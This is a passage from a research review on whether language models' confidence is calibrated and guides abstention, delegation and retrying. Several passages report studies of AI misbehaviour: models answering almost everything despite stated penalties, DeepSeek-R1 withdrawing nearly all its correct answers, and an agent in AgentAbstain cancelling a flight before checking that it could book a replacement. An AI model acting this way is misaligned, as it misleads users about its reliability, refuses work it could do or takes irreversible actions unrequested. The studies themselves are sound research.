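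Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors by itself, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Their experiment doesn't fully show this, since their models made their predictions before answering. A model that examines a finished answer may have more information to use, as Gemma 3 seems to have had when it rejected some of its own errors.

The results also don't transfer directly to models trained with a reward for stated confidence. Yax and colleagues used supervised training, and their trained models never wrote a confidence. They measured confidence from a written percentage before training and with a probe afterward, so the rise from 0.04 to 0.73 combines whatever the model learned with the benefit of reading its activations instead of its words. The models were small, and the questions required recall or quick calculation, not long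 reasoning.

### Teaching models to state a consistency-based confidence

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained what models write. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. For each training question they sampled ten answers and took the most common one as the answer the model should give. The share of samples that matched it was the consistency score, s. The target confidence was

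target = a(s) + noise

where a(s) is the share of right answers among all questions in the dataset with that consistency score. If eight of ten samples agree, for example, the target might be only 0.35, because the model is often consistently wrong on difficult questions. The noise, of up to 0.05 in either direction, discouraged the model from memorizing a few fixed values.

The training datasets were MMLU-Pro, TriviaQA and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. On new questions from the dataset it was trained on, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell by 0.57 on average and its AUROC rose by 0.17. On GSM8K, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Accuracy hardly changed, so better answers can't explain the improvement.

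The drop of 0.57 partly reflects how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. To spread the consistency scores more evenly, they removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed, from both the training and test sets. The model usually gets such questions right, so the remaining ones contained an unusually large share of errors, and a model that is nearly always confident appears especially poorly calibrated on them. Before training, the calibration error on GSM8K was 0.75.

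Steyvers and colleagues then trained the model on all three datasets together and tested it on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench). Overall, AUROC rose by 0.05 and calibration error fell by 0.03. Calibration error fell from 0.23 to 0.18 in medicine and from 0.33 to 0.20 in law, but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA, even though AUROC improved there.

One control experiment helps explain why calibration might transfer badly. GPT-4.1-mini was trained to state its raw consistency score, without converting it into accuracy. On the familiar datasets, AUROC was practically the same as with the conversion, but calibration error was 0.27 higher. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones therefore came from consistency. The conversion only adjusted the numbers, based on how often consistent answers were right in each training dataset. A conversion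 fitted to difficult science questions can adjust confidence too much or too little on questions about misconceptions.

This agrees with what Yax and colleagues found, but Steyvers and colleagues built consistency into the training targets, so their models could hardly have learned anything else. Yax and colleagues used accuracy as the target, and their models' stated confidence still tracked consistency.

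### What failed transfer says about a shared signal

Steyvers and colleagues gave the models a second task that required a judgement of confidence but no number. The model was given two questions and had to choose the one it was more likely to answer correctly, then answer both. They scored the choices against correctness, using pairs in which the model got exactly one question right, and against consistency.

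Training on this task improved the choices, more clearly when scored against consistency (a gain of 0.12) than against correctness (0.05). But training on one task did not reliably help with the other. After training to state a confidence, GPT-4.1-mini was no better at choosing between questions from the unfamiliar subjects. Its score did not change overall against correctness and fell by 0.02 against consistency. Training on choices did not improve stated confidence either, as these AUROCs for GPT-4.1-mini show.

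| Training | TruthfulQA | MetaMedQA | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Stating confidence | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Choosing between questions | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Both tasks | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

If both tasks relied on one internal estimate, training that made it more accurate should have improved both. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned two separate routines. This is discouraging for anyone who wants confidence to guide behavior, because choosing which question to attempt is close to a decision, and it did not improve when the models' stated confidence became more accurate.

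The failure doesn't rule out a shared signal. Training may have left the signal as it was and taught the model only how to turn it into a number. Comparing two questions requires the model to hold two estimates at once, and practice at writing numbers might not help with that.

The results of training on both tasks together give some support to this alternative. Joint training improved stated confidence on the unfamiliar subjects more than training on confidence alone, raising AUROC by a further 0.03 and lowering calibration error by 0.04. GPT-4.1-mini's choices also scored higher against consistency, at 0.73 compared with 0.67 after training on choices alone. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that joint training leads the model to use partly shared representations of uncertainty.

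But Llama's choices got worse with joint training (the same score fell from 0.69 to 0.66), although its stated confidence improved. More varied training data could also explain the gains without any shared representation, and Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether joint training changes the representations or only how well the model reads them out. Activation steering could help settle this. If one direction in the activations shifted both the stated number and the choice between questions, the two tasks would share a signal.

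### Does a model predict itself better than another model can?

Calling consistency tracking "first-person" implies that the model has privileged access to its own state. Researchers test this by giving a second model the same evidence and comparing the two models' predictions. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues for this comparison using the example of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Earlier work found that a model could correctly report its own temperature after writing a sentence. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a different model can infer the temperature equally well from the same prompt and sentence. Models also tend to report a high temperature when the prompt asks for a "crazy" sentence, regardless of the actual setting.

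In an early test on correctness, Kadavath and colleagues took two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text, and trained each to predict whether it could answer trivia questions. They then looked at the questions that only one model got right.

| | Questions only model A got right | Questions only model B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 0.46 | 0.41 |
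| B's average P(IK) | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Each model's estimated chance of success was higher on the questions it could answer, but only by about six percentage points. Kadavath and colleagues also trained each model to predict the other's success. Model B predicted its own success better than model A predicted model B's (AUROC 0.87 against 0.85), but both predicted model A's success equally well.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found a larger advantage when models predicted their own behavior rather than whether they would be correct. They asked, for example, whether a model would continue a number sequence with an even or an odd number, or what the second character of its reply would be. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own behavior, then trained GPT-4o on the same kind of facts about Llama. Llama predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately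 than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o is generally the stronger model. When further training changed a model's behavior, its predictions changed accordingly. The ability did not extend to long outputs such as stories, or to related tasks outside the training.

Later tests disagree about whether a model has information about its own behavior that other models lack. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict their own behavior and each other's. Each model, once trained on the other's behavior, predicted it as well as the other model did. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped to predict its behavior on other inputs more than an explanation from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. Some of the models could draw on their written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared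 in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any.

A model could have an advantage in predicting its own behavior but not in predicting whether it is correct. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may internally work out its reply to an imagined question and then read off the property it needs, such as the reply's second character. The same process could show how settled the model's answer is, but not whether the answer is true, because that also depends on the world.

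Tests on correctness mostly fit this expectation. *Generalized Correctness Models* found that Llama and Qwen had no advantage in judging their own answers, and that a record of a model's past performance was more useful than being the same model. When Qwen3-8B trained on the results of eight models together, its predictions were 2.2 percentage points more accurate on average than those of copies that each trained on one model's results. This looks like third-person knowledge. It transferred less well to new datasets, as did the accuracy tracking that Yax and colleagues found.

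Ashuach and colleagues found a small exception on the roughly 20% of factual questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong. On these questions, a classifier that read the model's own activations closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside classifier and perfect discrimination. This advantage was absent in the early layers and grew through the later ones, as we would expect if it reflected whether the model had retrieved a fact. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, showed the same advantage on two of the three factual datasets. These results show that the activations contain this extra information, but not that a model uses it when it states a confidence.

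Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question, yes or no. When one model said yes and another said no, Moran and Whiting checked whether the one that said yes did better. The rank correlation was only 0.04 on general-knowledge questions, and it disappeared among models of similar accuracy. The models mostly agreed about which questions looked hard but differed in how readily they said yes.

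The average judgement of all the models was often a better predictor of whether a model would answer correctly than that model's own judgement. For Claude 3 Haiku on general-knowledge questions, the average had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Haiku's own judgement over 20 attempts.

Moran and Whiting found that reasoning models were often solving maths problems before saying whether they could, which made maths look like an exception. Those predictions are informative, but the information comes from attempting the problem first. The study's limits also favor a negative result, because a single yes or no hides finer differences in confidence and none of the models had been trained to make these predictions.

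Newer models don't necessarily state more informative confidence on unfamiliar tasks. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to work out the age of an answer's author. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the correlation between stated confidence and being right was only 0.12. Several other models were more confident when they were wrong. Across the six, stated confidence was a far more reliable indicator of which model had answered than of whether the answer was correct.

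Yax and colleagues did not have their models predict one another, so their first-person interpretation still needs this kind of test. Models trained on similar text may give inconsistent answers to the same questions, so a second model could predict the first model's consistency from the question. The test is therefore most useful on questions that one model answers consistently and another does not. If a model's trained predictions tracked its own consistency on those questions, and a second model with the same training data could not predict it as well, the predictions would depend on the first model's own state and not just on how hard the question looks.

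## Whether models decline to answer when their confidence is low

Even if a model's confidence reflects how settled its answer is rather than whether it is true, it could still be useful if the model declined the questions on which it was least sure. Abstention is a convenient action to test because a scoring rule determines exactly when it pays. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing, then by Koriat and Goldsmith's formula, giving an answer with probability p of being right pays on average only when

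p > λ / (1 + λ)

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, 50 from a group it answers with 90% accuracy and 50 from a group it answers with 30% accuracy. Its average score depends on the penalty and on which questions it answers:

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Answers everything | Declines the weak half | Declines everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 56 | 44.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 30 | 0 |
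| 10 | 91% | −340 | −5 | 0 |

With a penalty of 3, answering everything scores −60 (60 right answers minus three times 40 wrong ones), while declining the weak half scores +30. A model that follows the rule but states 60% on every question declines everything and scores 0. A model that states 95% for the strong half and 80% for the weak half can tell them apart, but it still answers everything and scores −60.

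With a penalty of 10, the best policy is to decline every question, which a model can do without knowing which ones are harder. Very high penalties therefore test only whether a model responds to the penalty, while moderate ones also test whether it declines the questions it is more likely to get wrong.

### Adding an option to abstain

Kumaran and colleagues, whose study supplied the question about the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, tested abstention in four phases. They gave each of 1,000 SimpleQA questions four options: the right answer, a similar wrong one, a dissimilar one and an unrelated one ("Golden Gate" for the award question). In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four. The researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option, then used another 1,000 questions to rescale these probabilities to match accuracy better.

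The second phase added a fifth option, abstaining, to the same questions. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. The table compares the four models, all older than the best models of December 2026. The accuracies on answered questions are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

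| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Abstained | Accuracy on questions it answered | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 68% |

GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was an estimated 77%. That threshold would suit a scoring rule that gives one point for a right answer and deducts about 3.3 for a wrong one, though the prompt mentioned no points. The estimate depends on which other variables are in the fitted model, since the published coefficients for confidence alone put the threshold at 56%.

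GPT-4o's answer probability predicted which questions it would decline far better than anything else the researchers tried. Its standardized effect was about ten times that of question difficulty, retrieved documents or wording. A ten-percentage-point increase in that probability lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. But the relationship was loose, with a pseudo-R² of only 0.11 for answer probability alone, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Stated confidence improved the predictions further in all four models, even though it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60). Kumaran's later study of commitment found the same pattern.

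GPT-4o abstained often but not very selectively. If its answers had stayed the same in both phases, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined and 69% of those it answered. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, abstaining would have lowered its score from 27 to 17 points per 100 questions. With a penalty of 3, abstaining would have raised its score from −45 to −10, still below the 0 it would have scored by declining every question.

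GPT-4o's answer probability could have supported better choices about which questions to decline. Its AUROC was 0.90 on the questions used for rescaling and 0.75 on the 1,000 test questions. As a rough estimate from the lower figure, declining the 56.6% of questions with the lowest confidence would have raised accuracy on the questions it answered to about 82%. This assumes that confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width.

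Something besides measured confidence must therefore also affect whether a model declines. Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma's activations just before it answered, when it had no option to abstain, and these activations helped predict which questions it would later decline. They still did so, with an AUROC of 0.77, after the researchers removed what answer probability and stated confidence could explain. Difficulty, wording and retrieved documents explained little of the remaining signal, and the researchers leave open what it represents. It doesn't seem to be hidden knowledge of which answers are right, because a probe trained to detect correctness added nothing to the two confidence measures when predicting abstention (AUROC 0.51).

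### Steering abstention

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's activations towards high or low confidence on 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% in the low-confidence condition and 53.7% in the high-confidence one, so the extra abstentions were again only slightly more likely to be on questions it would have got wrong.

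The change in abstention shows that something in the vector affects whether the model abstains. But the vector may represent a tendency to abstain as well as confidence, because the researchers built it from questions chosen by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining.

Kumaran and colleagues estimated statistically that 67% of the effect ran through confidence and 26% through a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But they measured the change in confidence as the change in that same gap between answering and abstaining. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the gap fell below zero. A measure this close to the decision would explain much of the effect whatever the vector represented.

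The two groups of questions used to build the vector differed more in the average probability of the chosen answer (0.64 against 0.29) than in that of the abstain option (0.12 against 0.27), which favors the researchers' interpretation. Kumaran's later experiment on Gemma 4 steered with a vector built from stated confidence, so it doesn't depend on how these groups differed, and it also changed how often the model abstained. The two experiments make it likely that confidence causes some abstention, but the 67% is not a reliable estimate of how much.

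### Telling the model its threshold

In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues changed the instructions instead of the activations. They told each model to silently estimate the probability that its answer was right, and to give the answer only if that probability was above a stated threshold. Otherwise it was to choose a fifth option, which meant consulting a model that had all the correct answers. They varied the threshold from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

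All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, and confidence measured in the first phase still helped predict which questions they declined. But none followed the instruction exactly. A model with 80% confidence should switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passes 80%. At that confidence, DeepSeek was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 76%, Qwen at 67%, Gemma at 54% and GPT-4o at only 46%. Raising the threshold by ten points increased GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by only about one point.

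How often Gemma abstained depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. The researchers used the paraphrase that produced the most abstention. Results from the original prompt alone would have suggested that Gemma could not follow a threshold at all.

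### Raising the penalty

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models the payoffs instead of the threshold. Its test, RiskEval, uses the same scoring as the rule above, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The prompt stated the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstaining, then asked for the model's "best answer" and its confidence. The questions came from GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam and GSM8K.

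The ten models included small versions of GPT-5, two Gemini Flash models and two open models that reason in writing. They kept answering almost every question, however high the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence hardly changed, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. But they should have declined more questions as the penalty rose.

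The next table shows results for five of the models on GPQA Diamond, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. A decision fits the rule if the model answered when its stated confidence was above the threshold or abstained when its stated confidence was below it. The last two columns give average scores divided by 1 + λ, first for the model's own decisions and then for a program that applies the rule to the model's stated confidence.

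| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Decisions that fit the rule | Score, own decisions | Score, rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 0.07 | 42.0% | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 82.6% | 0.07 | 16.0% | −0.107 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5 mini | 85.9% | 0.09 | 16.0% | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5 nano | 67.5% | 0.09 | 0.5% | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.7% | 0.26 | 23.7% | −0.289 | −0.019 |

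GPT-5 nano is the clearest case. Its stated confidence was fairly well calibrated and averaged 67.5%, but even under the lowest of these penalties, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. GPT-5 nano answered practically every question, although its stated confidence implied that it should have declined nearly all of them.

The scores in the last column are close to 0, the score a model would earn by declining every question. At these penalties, the program improved scores mostly by making the models decline, rather than by selecting their best answers. The results therefore show that the models didn't adjust to the size of the penalty, but not that they would choose poorly which questions to answer under a moderate one. Averaged over all penalties, the program helped GPT-5 mini less, raising its score from 0.252 to 0.320.

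Good calibration on GPQA Diamond also didn't carry over to harder questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Flash stated 89% confidence on average, with a calibration error of 0.50. Applying the rule to those stated confidences at high penalties gave a score of −0.169, worse than never answering. The model's confidence on this exam was wrong, and the model also didn't act on it.

Wang and colleagues also tried a second prompt that told the models to use their confidence to decide, and to abstain if it was too low. Abstention barely changed, so it is unlikely that the models kept answering because the option to decline was unclear. Training is a more plausible cause, since ordinary reinforcement learning favors guessing over "I don't know", and a sentence in the prompt about points may not be enough to counteract that.

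### Handing questions to a teammate

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) drew on the animal experiments and tested models without asking for their confidence. In its Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. The prompt includes a record of earlier questions, from which the model can work out how often the teammate is right. This accuracy sets the threshold for passing, as the penalty did. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should pass every question that it has less than a 60% chance of answering correctly.

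Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 without reasoning and several Gemini models. The questions came from GPQA and SimpleQA, in both multiple-choice and short-answer versions. Every model first answered all the questions outside the game. The main result is the correlation between getting a question right beforehand and choosing to answer it in the game, controlling for surface cues. Those cues included the topic, the type of answer, the length of the question and, for GPQA, how difficult people rated it. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

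Many of the models showed a positive correlation, but it never exceeded 0.3, and few models showed one on all four sets of questions. Newer models generally did better. Correctness is a harsh standard, though, because a model can act on its confidence even when that confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the spread of the model's answer probabilities, the best model's correlation was nearly 0.5. Most of the models that provided such probabilities showed a significant correlation on both multiple-choice sets.

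The models also relied heavily on cues that an outside observer could use, and often used them badly. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were associated with higher accuracy, so in those cases the models were delegating questions they were better at. For example, several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, although they did better than average on them.

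Some models hardly delegated at all, even when the teammate's record was perfect. GPT-5 had the strongest bias towards answering, and the other OpenAI models shared it. A model's choices helped the team in only a few cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model whose team did better than either member would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA.

To check that models weren't delegating merely because no answer stood out, Ackerman ran a version of the game in which they output only their decision to answer or delegate. Models could still succeed. But when models chose to answer in the original game, they changed nearly 30% of their answers from the earlier test, so the earlier results are an imperfect guide to what they knew when they made the decision.

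### Why the results differ

The results seem to conflict, but they answer somewhat different questions:

| Test | What the model learned about when to abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Option to abstain | A warning to be careful | Models declined 27% to 82% of questions, more often when confidence was low |
| Stated threshold | The confidence it needed | Models abstained more as the threshold rose |
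| RiskEval | Points for each outcome | Models answered nearly everything at any penalty |
| Delegate Game | The teammate's record | Most models passed on the questions they were unsure of slightly more often |

A model can decline to give its least confident answers without adjusting for the penalty for wrong answers. In the fitted curve for abstention, confidence then affects the decision, but the penalty doesn't move the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues mainly measured the effect of confidence, while Wang and colleagues measured the effect of the penalty, so both findings can be true of the same model.

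Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B in their four-phase study, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. When a model almost never abstains, its answers vary too little to show whether confidence guides abstention. The models in RiskEval also rarely abstained, and Wang and colleagues treated that as their main result. The four-phase study's finding that confidence predicts abstention therefore applies to models that abstain often enough for the relationship to be measured.

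Prompts also explain part of the difference. The instruction that it is better to be safe than sorry encourages abstention, and Kumaran's later study found that removing it halved GPT-4o's abstention rate. RiskEval's prompt encourages answering by requesting a best answer. It also asks for the answer before the confidence, so a model that doesn't reason first may already have committed to an answer when it states its confidence. The multiple-choice questions made abstaining as easy as choosing any other option, while RiskEval's models had to write "ABSTAIN" in place of an answer.

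RiskEval also required the models to turn the penalty into a confidence threshold themselves. An experimenter could isolate that step by giving the same model the same questions twice, once with a penalty of 3 and once with an equivalent instruction to answer only when its confidence is above 75%. If the model abstained only under the second prompt, the problem would be in working out the threshold or trying to maximize its score, not in using its confidence.

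### Keeping or withdrawing an answer

Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, adapted Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment for 20 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The battery has 524 items in six tasks, covering subjects such as learning invented words, inferring what other people believe and comparing magnitudes. In five of the tasks, the model answers and then chooses whether to keep or withdraw its answer, and whether to bet on it. The main measure is

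withdraw delta = P(withdraw | wrong) − P(withdraw | right)

A model that keeps everything scores 0, and so does one that withdraws everything.

Eight models had an average delta of at least 15 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, at 39.4, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 31.6, while GPT-5.4 had 27.9. Four Gemini models and a reasoning version of Qwen kept nearly every answer, right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, even though all its answers were right on four of the tasks. Its withdrawals carried no information about errors, although a count of abstentions alone would make it look extremely cautious.

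More accurate models did not generally have higher deltas. GLM-5 was the most accurate model after Cacioli set DeepSeek-R1 aside, but it ranked ninth by delta. Larger models didn't consistently have higher deltas either. On the task designed to measure calibration, delta rose with size in the GPT-5.4 family, fell among the Qwen models and stayed flat among the Gemma models.

Some of these figures are based on very few errors. Sonnet's delta of 93 points on the task about magnitudes depends on just two wrong answers, since it got 97.7% of the 88 items right. Without that task, Sonnet's average delta would fall from 39.4 to 26. Each model also took the battery only once.

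The models failed most clearly on six items designed to mislead them. Seventeen of the 20 got all six wrong, but kept every answer and bet on each one.

In the sixth task, the model chooses whether to answer without help, ask for a hint or decline. A right answer earns full credit without help and half credit after a hint, while declining earns a quarter, so answering without help is the best choice whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered 98.6% of these items without help. Cacioli interprets this as monitoring that doesn't lead to regulation, since both models were good at withdrawing wrong answers afterwards. But Sonnet averaged 0.91 credits per item, so it must have been right about nine times in ten and could have gained very little by asking for more hints. The payoffs were too mild to show whether it would ask for a hint or decline when it should.

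### Abstention in newer models

For tool-using agents, abstaining can mean leaving an action undone. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail, so that the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other, for example because information is missing, two records conflict or a tool fails. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of 17 models, with 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. In one failure, an agent cancelled a flight before finding out that it couldn't book the replacement. The results don't show whether agents act despite low confidence, because these agents may not have noticed the problem in the task.

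Developers and independent testers also report how often new models abstain on factual questions. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy in a test of factual recall by the firm Artificial Analysis. When it didn't answer correctly, though, it was more likely than many other models to give a wrong answer instead of declining, and it ranked only 15th on this measure.

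Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 abstains less than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score is slightly lower than that of Mythos 5, a difference within the margin of error, and higher than those of all other Claude models.

A net score also depends on the penalty chosen for wrong answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, describes the score as right answers minus wrong ones, which means a penalty of 1 and a confidence threshold of 50%. If the September card uses the same formula, the nearly unchanged score means only about half of Mythos 5.1's additional answers were right. With a penalty of 3, those answers would have lowered its score by an average of about 1 point each.

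## Whether confidence guides checking, retrying and asking for help

A model with low confidence in its answer can decline the question, reason for longer, try again, look for a mistake, or pass the question to a tool or an expert. Unlike declining, the other options can correct a wrong answer, but they take time or money.

### Thinking longer

Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, had nine models rate themselves twice on each of 100 problems in text, code and images. Before solving a problem, and without working anything out, the model rated from 0 to 1 whether it felt it knew the answer. After solving it, the model gave a second number for how likely its answer was to be right. Cao and colleagues call the first rating feeling of knowing and the second judgement of learning, after Nelson and Narens, although the second is confidence in an answer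 already given.

Most of the models were right more often when they gave higher confidence ratings. The AUROC of the second rating was 0.87 for GPT-OSS, 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.66 for Gemma 4. But the models did not reliably reason more when their confidence was low. Anthropic's models mostly wrote less on problems where they were confident, while several open models wrote more. Cao and colleagues conclude that the models' confidence is useful, but that the models don't use it to decide how much to reason.

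Reasoning length is a weak test of control, though. The model gives its second rating after it has finished reasoning, so that rating can't have guided how long it reasoned. Low confidence also may not call for more effort. People search their memory for longer when their feeling of knowing is strong, which makes sense if the search is then more likely to succeed. If a model rates its chance of success as low however long it reasons, it may be right to stop early. Mixing text, code and image problems may also have hidden a pattern within each kind.

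*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that, on maths problems alone, the length of an answer predicted whether it was right with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 in eight models. The highest value came from Gemma 3 27B, which has had no training in long reasoning. In models that handle both images and text, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that longer reasoning goes with lower confidence. This pattern would appear if models used their confidence to decide how long to reason, but it could also appear without that, because hard problems take more steps to solve.

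Models also tend to keep reasoning when they could stop. In *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, Razaviyayn and Feizi (2026) found that successful reasoning often reaches a high-confidence answer early. When an external rule tracked the confidence of intermediate answers and ended the reasoning accordingly, the models used 25% to 50% fewer tokens than when they were left to finish.

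### Retrying under an outside controller

Cao and colleagues then built a program, which they call a metacognitive harness, that acts on the model's two ratings. It works in five steps:

1. The model rates its feeling of knowing, once per problem.
2. It solves the problem and rates its confidence in the answer, with a short reason.
3. A simple classifier turns the two ratings into a probability that the answer is right. Cao and colleagues fitted it beforehand to the model's ratings and results on the 100 problems. If the probability is high enough (0.7 in their smaller tests), the program accepts the answer.
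4. Otherwise the model tries again, up to four attempts in total. It sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not its earlier working, and the prompt tells it to use a different method.
5. If the model has made more than one attempt, a separate judge reads them all in random order, without the ratings, and selects one.

One question asked for the present-day Vietnamese province where the Ming general Mu Sheng suffered his first major defeat. Sonnet 4.6 rated its feeling of knowing at 0.30 and its confidence in its first answer at 0.18. The program used all four attempts, each naming a different province, and the judge picked the right one, Nam Dinh. On an easy programming problem, the model also rated its feeling of knowing at 0.30, but its confidence after solving the problem was 0.99, so the program stopped after one attempt.

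Cao and colleagues ran the full system only on Sonnet 4.6, the one model whose ratings passed all their checks of discrimination and calibration. They tested it on 1,859 problems: 668 expert-level questions, 388 programming problems and 803 visual problems. The table compares the system with a single attempt and with two methods that don't use the ratings.

| Method | Average attempts | Cost per problem | Expert questions | Programming | Visual | All |
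|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.0 | $0.29 | 48.0% | 74.3% | 36.1% | 48.3% |
| Critique and revise | 1.5 | $0.45 | 53.0% | 80.6% | 38.2% | 52.4% |
| Four attempts, then combine | 4.0 | $1.42 | 57.0% | 83.4% | 36.5% | 53.7% |
| Controller | 2.4 | $0.78 | 60.0% | 84.3% | 41.1% | 56.9% |

Sonnet's two ratings contain usable information about its errors. The controller uses only these ratings to decide whether to stop, so if they were uninformative, it would accept right and wrong answers at the same rate. In a smaller test on 100 problems, 76.7% of the answers it accepted at the first attempt were right, compared with 42.6% of the answers accepted by a program that stopped at random but made the same average number of attempts.

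The argument that Sonnet lacks control rests on the problems where it had doubts. When Sonnet had low confidence in its first answer, that answer was right 16% of the time, and the controller raised accuracy to 42%. For medium confidence, accuracy rose from 36% to 55%, and for high confidence it fell slightly, from 67% to 64%. So Sonnet could solve many of the problems it doubted, but it got them wrong in a single pass. But it had no way to request another attempt, so the experiment doesn't show that it would have failed to use that option.

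### How much of the gain comes from confidence

Making four independent attempts and having a model combine them, without any confidence ratings, raised accuracy by 5.3 points, more than half of the controller's 8.6-point gain. About three fifths of the controller's remaining advantage came from the visual problems. Besides using confidence, the controller also bases later attempts on feedback from earlier ones, and its judge has to choose an existing answer instead of combining several.

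A fairer comparison keeps the rest of the system but retries at random. Cao and colleagues did this on the smaller set, where a single attempt got 44.0% right, random retries 45.7% and the controller 47.0%. With only 100 problems, the margin of error on the controller's result is about ten points either way, so the test can't show whether confidence improved accuracy. The evidence for savings is stronger, since the controller needed 2.4 attempts per problem instead of four and cost about half as much.

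The ratings also do little to identify which attempt is right. Sonnet's confidence varied more than five times as much between problems as between attempts at the same problem. Choosing the most confident of four attempts scored 44.0%, the same as a single attempt. Sonnet would produce ratings like these if it were judging how hard each problem looks. A controller could use that judgement even if the model had no access to what went wrong in a particular attempt.

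### Noticing a mistake while reasoning

To correct itself during a solution, a model has to notice the step that went wrong. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested this on four small open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models solved maths problems step by step and wrote two percentages after each step, one for their confidence in that step and one for their confidence that the whole solution was still on track. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first mistake in each faulty solution. Theron checked 30 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 28.

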